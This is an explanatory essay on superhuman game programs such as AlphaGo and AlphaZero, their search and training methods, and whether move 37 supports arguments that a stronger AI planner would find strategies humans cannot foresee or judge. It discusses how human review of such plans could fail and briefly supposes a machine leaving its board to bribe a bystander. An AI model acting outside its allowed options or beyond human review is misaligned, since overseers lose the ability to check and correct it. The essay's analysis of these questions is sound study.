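# Superhuman game-playing programs and strategies humans had not found

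## What is claimed from superhuman game play?

A superhuman game-playing program is one that beats the best human players in games where neither side gets a head start. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs did not reach this level until March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from only the rules.

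Some of the programs' winning moves surprised strong players, who at times took them for mistakes. The most famous example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Several writers on AI risk, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from such moves that a much stronger planner acting in the real world would also reach its goals by routes that people had not thought of and might not recognise as good even if they saw them. How well board games support this argument depends on what happened in the games and on how they differ from the real world.

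### Games, planners and ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, though a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the aim is to control more territory than the opponent. Chess is played on 64 squares with 32 pieces, many of which move in different ways, and a player wins by trapping the enemy king. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go, and the number of possible positions at roughly 10^47 and 10^170. No human or machine can look at all of them. A chess position can change abruptly through the loss of a queen or a checkmate, but a player can usually see the danger by looking ahead. In Go, a stone may affect play until the last moves of the game, far beyond what anyone can calculate, so players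 have to rely on judgment.

Both are closed games, meaning the rules are fixed and fully known, every position has a complete list of legal moves, and the result is unambiguous. Open-world planning means choosing actions when the planner knows only part of the rules, nobody has listed the possible actions, and outcomes may be slow or unclear.

A planner of either kind needs a model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of an action. In a closed game, the rules provide an exact model without any extra work. Search means examining possible sequences of future moves before choosing a move. Someone who thinks "if I take the bishop, she takes back, and then my rook is loose" is searching, with the rules of chess as the model.

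A planner can't search every possibility, so it also needs a way to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions where its search stops. AlphaZero does both with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which indicates how much attention the move deserves. The value estimates how the game will end, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The network learns both through self-play, in which the program plays games against itself and adjusts its estimates to fit the results.

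An engine is a program that plays or analyses a board game. Engines and people are both ranked by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the expected score per game for a player rated D points above the opponent as 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. Equally rated players expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. TechSpot puts the chess engine Stockfish at around 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, which would mean an expected score of about 99%. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

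Superhuman play can still contain errors. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position where Stockfish overrated a material advantage and recommended a line that led only to a draw.

### The argument in four steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from games runs as follows.

1. In closed games, stronger planners reach winning options outside the human repertoire, the set of moves that strong human players would seriously consider in a position.
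2. They do so because they consider more possibilities and judge them better.
3. The open world offers at least as many unexplored options as a closed game does.
4. So a stronger planner with an accurate enough model of the world will find plans that people neither foresee nor readily evaluate.

The parts of this argument come from several texts by Yudkowsky. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that professionals failed to predict AlphaGo because it searched so many possibilities, and failed to appreciate its moves because they did not know what those moves would lead to. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, makes the argument more general. It argues that a powerful AI searches options that people do not, and that its outputs take effect through a world that people only partly know, so nobody can tell from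 inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

Yudkowsky wrote his 2016 essay after the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee and posted it during the third. He then added a preface saying that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partially invalidated the essay. He still held that its points applied to chess, where engines had been much stronger than human players for years.

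Premise 1 requires only that some winning options lie outside the human repertoire, so it is compatible with a great deal of overlap between human and program play. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings by itself and played each frequently during training.

Premise 2 combines two explanations, more search and better judgement, and one can hold without the other. In the same paper, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero did not lose a single game of their hundred-game match. Its advantage over Stockfish therefore came from choosing better which positions to examine, not from examining more of them, though both engines examine vastly more than a human player does. The distinction matters when extending the argument beyond games, because AlphaZero acquired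 its judgement from an enormous number of practice games, each with a result that the rules settled without dispute. More computing power will let a planner search more in almost any setting, but it is much less clear how a planner could get that kind of practice in diplomacy or biology.

Premise 3 is easy to grant if it is only about the number of options. Yudkowsky goes further and holds that richer domains widen the gap between a stronger mind and a weaker one. But a mind has to find an option before it can use it, so the conclusion depends heavily on its condition of an "accurate enough model". A chess engine is given the rules of chess, while a mind in a richer domain may have to work out how that domain behaves.

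### Three things a startling move might show

The conclusion is that people will not foresee the plans and will not readily evaluate them. These two claims need separate evidence, but stories about machine moves tend to blur them. A commentator's surprise may mean that nobody expected the move, that it looked bad, or that it made no sense even afterwards, and an example can show one of these without showing the others.

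Failure to anticipate a player's moves is the easiest claim to establish and supports the least, as it depends on the observer as much as on the player. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarks that he cannot predict the next move of either Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster, and would make the same guess for both. He also describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict a single turn, although you can predict quite confidently that you will arrive, and this does not imply that the friend is a genius. An agent can even be unpredictable while being worse than its observers, because it considers options they do not.

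A program's surprising moves are evidence that it has found something humans missed only if it has a record of winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You would then have the same expectations about each move from either opponent. But if Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse in the game than before, since it probably found something you missed. The same kind of move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so you should expect to do better.

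*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a move can surprise people who know the rules because nobody can see all the consequences of those rules, and a stronger player sees more of them. A surprising move from a proven winner therefore suggests that any list of what such a player might do is likely to be incomplete, and that a precaution that works by blocking the items on the list will have gaps. It does not show that people would have missed the danger if someone had pointed out the move.

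That requires people to have misjudged the move when they saw it. Surprise and misjudgement can each occur without the other. Someone stuck on a chess puzzle may never think of sacrificing the queen, yet confirm within seconds of being shown the sacrifice that it forces mate. Another player may think of the right move straight away and reject it as weak. Misjudgement threatens oversight by review, in which a person reads each plan and approves or vetoes it before anything happens. If experts look directly at a strong move and call it a mistake, their veto is not very reliable.

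Before counting a case, we need to check whether the move was actually good and how long the experts studied it. Winning the game doesn't prove the move was good, since a strong player can win despite a poor move. We can also infer little from experts' verdicts on a live broadcast about what they would conclude after a week. Yudkowsky proposed a shortcut for judging a move's quality. If you think X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you were wrong about X or about Y, much as you should distrust an easy pattern you spot in stock prices. This is a sensible bet when the other player is far stronger, but it isn't evidence that people misjudged a particular move, because it assumes the move was good. After the fourth game, Yudkowsky himself concluded that AlphaGo had played many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were stupid.

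The most demanding test is whether people still could not understand the move after they had time to study it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a workable standard: an expert understands a move if they can give the pros and cons that make it a top candidate, even if they cannot say why it beats the runner-up. Accepting that a move must be good because the computer chose it does not meet this standard. According to the essay, most of AlphaZero's chess moves are comprehensible in this sense, and many of the others become so once the expert plays through a few variations, though this is an impression rather than a count.

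If people often could not understand the machines' strategies even after long study, careful review would fail, and people could learn little from the machines beyond copying them. If such cases are rare, what looks like a limit on human understanding is often a shortage of time, and requiring a powerful planner to wait while people study its proposals would restore much of their oversight.

### Cognitive uncontainability

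In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. This depends on the observer as well as the domain. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but fully containable in the room, since the novice knows that it will not reach out and tip the board over. Applied to AlphaGo, the idea is that it often found moves the professionals were not considering, rather than moves they had considered and misjudged.

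In the strong form, the agent knows something we do not, and uses it to build a strategy that we would not rate highly even if we were shown it in advance. The standard example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the surfaces of the house would make sense to them, and so might letting water evaporate indoors, if they noticed the analogy with sweat. With enough computing power to go through any number of designs, they would eventually come across a drawing of an air conditioner, but they would reject it. They don't know that the pressure of a gas is connected to its temperature, so they would have no reason to expect cold air from the design. In game-program terms, their search reaches the winning move, but they discard it because their value estimate for it is too low, so more search would not help.

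Chess and Go are an imperfect match for the case of the 11th-century builder, who is missing a law of nature. A Go professional who misjudges a stone knows the rules completely and is missing only some of their consequences, which enough calculation could in principle supply. Yudkowsky concedes that Go is much less rich than the real world, and claims only that it shows the strong form on a small scale. The games can therefore be direct evidence about ignorance of consequences, but only an analogy for ignorance of laws.

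Even the strong form does not claim that humans could never understand. The builder had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and could have followed an explanation after a few lessons on heat and pressure, whereas a chimpanzee could not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "cognitive uncontainability" even more loosely, as another name for the unpredictability of AI, which covers only the failure to anticipate what an AI will do.

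Tic-tac-toe is so small that a person can learn to play it perfectly, and even the most intelligent opponent can then do no better than draw. Greater intelligence can therefore produce moves beyond human foresight only in domains that leave room for them. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *rich domain* gives two conditions: the space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and the known workings of the domain do not let us easily rule things out. Go clearly meets the first condition and partly meets the second. Nobody can easily prove which positions a player could force, but anyone can see that a stone will never slide to another point.

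In the same entry, Yudkowsky ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than Go on an abstract board. In his joking example, a machine could make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The rules of the game don't list such options, and nobody could list all the options available in the real world. AlphaGo was limited to choosing each move from at most 361 points. Lee Sedol could have listed all of those points beforehand, but he could not have followed each one through the games that might follow.

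## How do these programs find their moves?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero use both search and judgement, as premise 2 says. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy and the value to decide which lines of play to examine. The details matter for the argument because they determine when a program will examine a move that its own network rates as very unlikely, and what has to happen before it plays that move.

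### Monte Carlo tree search

The program keeps a tree of positions in memory. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to another position. A simulation is one pass through the tree, from the current position to a new position that the network then evaluates. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the four steps of each simulation in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo.

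1. Select: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under a fixed rule, until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before.
2. Expand: it adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move. It stores the policy's probability for each of these moves as the move's prior, which is therefore the network's opinion of the move before any search.
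3. Evaluate: the network estimates the value of the new position, from −1 to +1.
4. Back up: the program carries this estimate back along the path it took. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and the estimate enters the move's running average. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign flips at each step.

The selection rule in the first step is to choose the move with the largest

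Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

Here Q is the average evaluation from the simulations that have gone through this move, and it starts at 0. P is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations that have gone through any move available in the position, and n is the number that have gone through this one. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours exploring over sticking with what already looks good. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, sets c to 5.

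The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely visited. It starts out large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the program visits the move, since n is in the denominator. It also rises slowly while the program explores other moves, because N keeps growing. So the search begins with the moves that have high priors, but the results count for more as the number of simulations grows. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q, because a high average over a few visits may be a fluke.

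Classical chess engines use a different basic method, alpha-beta search, which looks at all moves to some depth and assumes that each side plays its best move, but skips branches that cannot change the result. If the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that one reply to a second move wins its queen, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first. Monte Carlo tree search rejects such a move more gradually. If three simulations through the move return 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6, its average is −0.1, and the average falls further as later simulations concentrate on the reply that led to the −0.6.

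Alpha-beta search works well when a quick formula can judge the positions at the end of each line, as in chess, but nobody had found such a formula for Go. The chess engine Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search at its core, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how the engine now adds a small neural network to its evaluation. In its pure form, alpha-beta search examines even a silly-looking queen sacrifice, because it examines everything up to its depth limit. AlphaGo did not have enough computing power to do this in Go. In its 2015 match against Fan Hui, the European champion, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Such a program will consider an odd-looking move only if the move has a decent prior or the program runs a great many simulations.

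### How many simulations does an unlikely move need?

In a hypothetical position with c = 5, the policy gives two ordinary moves priors of almost 0.5 each, and both turn out to be worth 0.05, a very slight advantage. A third move has a tiny prior and, like every untried move, starts with a value of 0.

At first the simulations alternate between the ordinary moves. After N simulations, each move has had about N/2 visits and its score is roughly 0.05 + 5/√N, which falls as N grows. The unlikely move has had no visits, so its score is 5·P·√N, which rises. The program tries the unlikely move when the two scores meet. This happens after about 110 simulations if its prior P is 0.01, and after about 26,000 if P is 0.0001.

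Suppose the unlikely move proves better, and the evaluations of the positions after it average 0.25. With a prior of 0.0001, its score after one visit is about 0.29, while the ordinary moves score 0.08. The next simulation also goes through it, as do the 13,000 after that. By then it has more visits than either ordinary move, so the program would play it.

| Prior of the unlikely move | Simulations before the first try | Simulations before it has the most visits, if worth 0.25 |
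|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 110 | about 1,350 |
| 0.001 | about 1,400 | about 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | about 26,000 | about 39,000 |

A low prior delays a good move without ruling it out, but a bad first evaluation does more harm. If the network had given a value of −0.2 to the first position after the move with the 0.0001 prior, the program would not have returned to that move until about a million simulations had passed. The program can therefore miss a move whose merits only show ten moves later, unless the network's early evaluations reflect them.

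The state of the game also matters, because untried moves start at 0, the value of an even game. When the ordinary moves are worth −0.3, an untried move starts with a higher value than they have, and the move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after only about 260 simulations. When they are worth +0.6, its first visit comes after about 1.5 million. Under this rule, a program is therefore much more likely to explore strange moves when it is losing than when it is comfortably ahead.

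Other programs start untried moves at a different value. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that during its training games Leela treats every untried move in the current position as a certain win, so that each legal move gets at least one look. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) found no such guarantee in AlphaGo's published design. It argues that move 37 had a very low prior and must have earned a very high value to overcome it.

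### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo's initial estimates of which moves were worth considering came from human games. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and trained a policy network to predict the human player's move. The network predicted correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

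AlphaGo's separate value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. DeepMind took only one position per game because, when it trained the network on whole human games, the network memorised their outcomes and predicted the winner poorly from new positions. AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing the game out to the end with a very fast but much weaker policy, and averaged the result with the value network's estimate.

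AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy that only imitated people than with the stronger policy, which was trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained to win concentrates on a single best one. A search benefits more from several candidate moves than from a single choice. AlphaGo's priors therefore estimated how likely a strong human was to play each move, while its values came largely from games between programs. When AlphaGo played a move that strong humans were unlikely to play, it did so because the values outweighed the priors.

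AlphaGo Zero did without the human games and the fast playouts. It had one network for both policy and value, which began with random settings and therefore played random moves. In each training game it ran a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. For every position it stored two things: the share of visits that each move had received in the search, and who went on to win the game. DeepMind then adjusted the network to make the following quantity smaller, along with a minor penalty for large settings:

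(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

The first term compares the network's value estimate v with the actual result z. The second term sums over all the moves in the position, where p is the policy's probability for a move and π is that move's share of the visits. This term is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares.

The network learns to predict the result of a search without running it. In the example, a search of 1,600 simulations gives the unlikely move with a prior of 0.01 about 39% of the visits, so training moves its prior from 0.01 towards 0.39. The next time a similar position comes up, the program starts with a higher prior for the move and can use its simulations to look further along that line. Searches that start from better priors give the network better results to learn from.

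DeepMind ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, predicted 49%, but it was beating the other network within a day. AlphaZero used the same kind of training as AlphaGo Zero.

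The loop has a weakness because training can only learn from what the prior lets the search find, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. With 1,600 simulations per move, the search in the example never tries the move with a prior of 0.0001, so its share of visits is zero and training gives the network no reason to raise the prior. AlphaGo Zero relied partly on chance to find such moves. In training games, it replaced a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise, which falls mostly on a few moves. If the 0.0001 move happens to draw 4% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.01, and the search tries it after about 110 simulations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* similarly points out that AlphaGo's self-play might never have explored moves like the 37th, in which case the value network would not have learned their worth.

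All of this assumes an exact model of the game. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero started with the complete rules, the legal moves in every position, and a few facts about the shape and symmetry of the board. It used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. Assuming around 150 moves a game, its three days of self-play involved roughly a trillion simulations, and because the rules were exact, none of them got the result of a move wrong.

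### How much strength comes from looking ahead?

One way to test how much these programs depend on search is to switch it off and let the network play the move its policy rates highest. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did it with AlphaZero and Leela in chess, and limited the versions with search to 400 simulations per move. Ratings from different tournaments are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

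| Program | Elo, policy alone | Elo, with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, single machine | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela, chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

Even with the smallest of these gaps, the version that searches would be expected to score about 96% against the version that doesn't. A very short search already helps. Ruoss and colleagues also tested players that used only the value network, evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best. AlphaZero gained 215 points this way compared with using its policy alone, and the share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 56% to 82%.

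In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela, the policy learned its judgement by imitating searches, so search contributed to the table's first column as well as to the gap. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search. Two years earlier, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0 was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144, and to reach that rating it needed a full search on 176 graphics processors.

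Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search during play. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play one another with longer and shorter searches. On the largest board, a program given ten times as much computing during training needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. This trade-off held until the program was looking at a single position per move and no longer searching.

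Jones had expected computing during play to add strength much more efficiently than computing during training, since a search only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. In Hex, the two turned out to be similarly efficient. For the argument from games, this means that the two halves of premise 2 are partly interchangeable. A program can find a move by searching further during play or by using what it learned from many searches in training.

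In the same experiments, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same figure. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the better pick wins. If so, a stronger program would find unfamiliar winning moves mainly because it had sampled more possibilities. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, and the result comes from one game with very simple rules.

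The smooth growth in strength is less unusual. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Elo also rises with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros, who did that work, calculate in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that if the same law holds for chess, shogi and Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to a hundred times smaller than the best size for their training time. That is a big assumption, because these games are so much larger. If it is correct, even these programs could have been a good deal stronger.

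### Chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess player that never searches during play. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in every position, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. The player uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95% of the test puzzles. Memorizing positions cannot explain these results, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

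Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Part of the difference may come from humans and programs being rated on different scales, but a chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

The player could also fail to win from a completely winning position. The network evaluates one position at a time and keeps no record of a plan, so when several moves all looked certain to win, it might start on one route to checkmate and switch to another on the next move. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five had winning chances above 99%. The program was therefore not entirely "without search" during play, and its training relied on search much more heavily, using about 8,900 days of Stockfish's computing time.

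Other networks evaluate positions in ways that would be hard to replace with search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a network that recognises a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break. It finds the only move that holds the draw and rates the position as drawn. A search might go through a great many uneventful moves without being able to conclude that the defence will always hold.

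Ruoss and colleagues say that a network trained on Stockfish's ratings is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish, and their network did not match it. This kind of training can store discoveries in a form that is quick to use. To surpass its teacher, a program needs a source of better answers than its network's initial estimates, and AlphaGo Zero used search for this.

### Does the network look ahead on its own?

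A network that plays well without an explicit search might rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb, or it might work through future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined this question in Leela's policy network. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them over 15 layers. Researchers can therefore change the numbers for one square and see how this affects the network's choice of move.

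Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single winning line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered version in which the best move was different. They ran the network on both, copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one, and measured how much less the network then favoured the right move. The effect was small for most squares but much larger for the square where the player's second move would land, even though the network only had to choose the first. In one of the later layers, the average drop would take the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. They also trained a small program to predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

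This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but it does not show how often. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, which favours positions where looking ahead is necessary. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a real search does. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz has since found signs that the network considers several lines and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the computation behind individual moves in a newer Leela network and found that it works on different candidate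 moves largely in parallel.

The internal look-ahead is unreliable, however. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can give checkmate in one move with the queen. The network gave that move 29% and a pawn capture 36%, apparently because it put too much weight on a defensive consideration.

Sandmann and colleagues found similar failures in 8,648 puzzles. They checked which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In these puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. The internal look-ahead was working normally. The last layers then shifted the choice towards safer play, which presumably helps in most positions but led to the wrong move here. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

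In 87% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, the classic example of a move that looks bad at first sight. Here the trained network of Leela, a superhuman engine, passes over the sacrifice much as a cautious human might, and the tree search then corrects the mistake. The puzzles were chosen so that Leela's policy alone solves none of them. With search, the engine finds the winning move in 54% of them when it can examine 8 positions, 92% with 128 positions, and 99% with 2,048.

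The selection rule explains why so little search is enough. The right move typically still had a prior of about 0.16, so the search soon tried it. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move its policy preferred, so the program only had to look one move ahead and evaluate the result. Positions are hard for this kind of search when the right move has a tiny prior and the value estimate is also wrong.

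Sandmann and colleagues compare this with how companies train language models to reason. The model writes many complete chains of reasoning for a problem, and training makes the ones that end in a correct answer more likely. This also turns the results of a search into first impressions. But no evaluation from partway through a chain is used to redirect the next attempt, so the model finds a correct chain only as often as its existing habits produce one. On this account, a bias like Leela's preference for safety would be harder to correct in such a model, because training would rarely include the solutions that the bias leads the model to overlook.

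## What did move 37 show?

Lee Sedol played White in the second game, on 10 March 2016. With move 36 he placed a stone about halfway up the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge, to extend a position he already held there. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a black stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, which gives the defender territory along the side and the attacker influence, meaning stones that face the open board and will help in later fights.

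Shoulder hits are common against stones on the third line. Against stones on the fourth line they give the opponent more territory, because each stone in a row there encloses three points between itself and the edge, compared with two on the third line. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players tend to avoid exchanges that are certain to strengthen the opponent in return for an uncertain gain. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, recalled in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo had played one on the fifth.

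### How the experts reacted

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, was commenting on the live English broadcast. He put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it elsewhere because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Such a mistake was quite possible, since the programmer Aja Huang sat opposite Lee beside a monitor showing AlphaGo's choices and placed the stones by hand, as RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes. Redmond later called the move creative and unique. After the game he said that AlphaGo had played some dangerous-looking moves but had made them work, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

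Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, was watching in Seoul. He said he had never seen a human play such a move, and called it beautiful.

Lee was away from the board having a cigarette when AlphaGo played the move, according to a review of a film about the match in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*. He then thought for nearly 15 minutes before pushing his stones up alongside AlphaGo's. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." His remark shows how his view of AlphaGo changed, but it reveals little about how good the move was.

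The experts therefore did misjudge the move, but only briefly. On the same day, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, explained how it fitted with AlphaGo's earlier play. Moves 13 and 15 had also broken with custom, because professionals would first have extended their position along the bottom of the board. AlphaGo added that extension only at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the arrangement work, bringing in about 10 points of territory. Kierulf wrote after AlphaGo had won, when it is easier to find merit in a move, but the explanation gives a reason for the move that a Go player can follow.

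### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google announced after the match that, based on DeepMind's data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure is a prediction about people, and AlphaGo could still choose such a move if its value estimates were high enough. Later retellings often leave out "by a human", which makes the figure sound like AlphaGo's estimate of the move's chance of success.

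The 1 in 10,000 figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds. There were 325 empty points on the board at move 37, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one 1 time in 325. Strong players concentrate on a handful of moves and almost never play the rest. If ten moves had a combined probability of 97%, the other 315 would average about 1 in 10,000 each. The figure therefore puts move 37 among the many moves that people ignore, nearly always for good reason. Move 37 was remarkable because it was one of these moves and was still good.

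AlphaGo learned to predict human moves from online games that were mostly between strong amateurs, so the probability it gave move 37 doesn't measure how often professionals would play it. Nobody could check a probability this small by watching people play, because the same position would have to come up tens of thousands of times. The figure is good evidence that the move was very unusual, but we shouldn't put much weight on the exact number.

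### Did the move win the game?

In the popular account, move 37 won the game. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), writing that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The British Go Association's match report also says the move was "apparently the turning point".

Some professionals saw the game differently even at the time. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but described Lee's reply as exquisite. He thought the lead changed several times afterwards, and he praised AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159 most highly. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes another professional, Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had used up his two hours and had only a minute for each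 move.

Go engines are now much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, and their analysis supports the less dramatic reading of move 37. David Wu, the main developer of the engine KataGo, reports that the evaluation of the position hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about equally good.

AlphaGo's steady evaluation would not be enough to show whether move 37 decided the game. An engine's evaluation already accounts for good play from both sides, so even a game-saving move leaves it unchanged if the engine had predicted that move. The more important finding is that AlphaGo had a more normal move available that was almost as good. A move can decide a game only if the alternatives would have led to a worse result.

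Move 37 was still a good move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the Go engine KataGo would have played one other move first, let White answer it, and then played the same shoulder hit. The professionals who first took move 37 for a mistake were wrong, but a player who avoided it for that reason would have lost little.

Hassabis's observation that the stone was useful later is compatible with all this. A stone near the middle of the board has a fair chance of mattering in some later fight, and a strong player with good judgement can put stones where that chance is high without foreseeing the fight. To show that the stone decided the game, we would have to compare its effect over those hundred moves with the effect of a stone played elsewhere.

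### Where the experts were further off

The experts had more trouble judging the game as a whole. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading. According to the British Go Association, even the DeepMind team was unsure towards the end, because the commentators kept changing their minds while AlphaGo's estimate kept rising.

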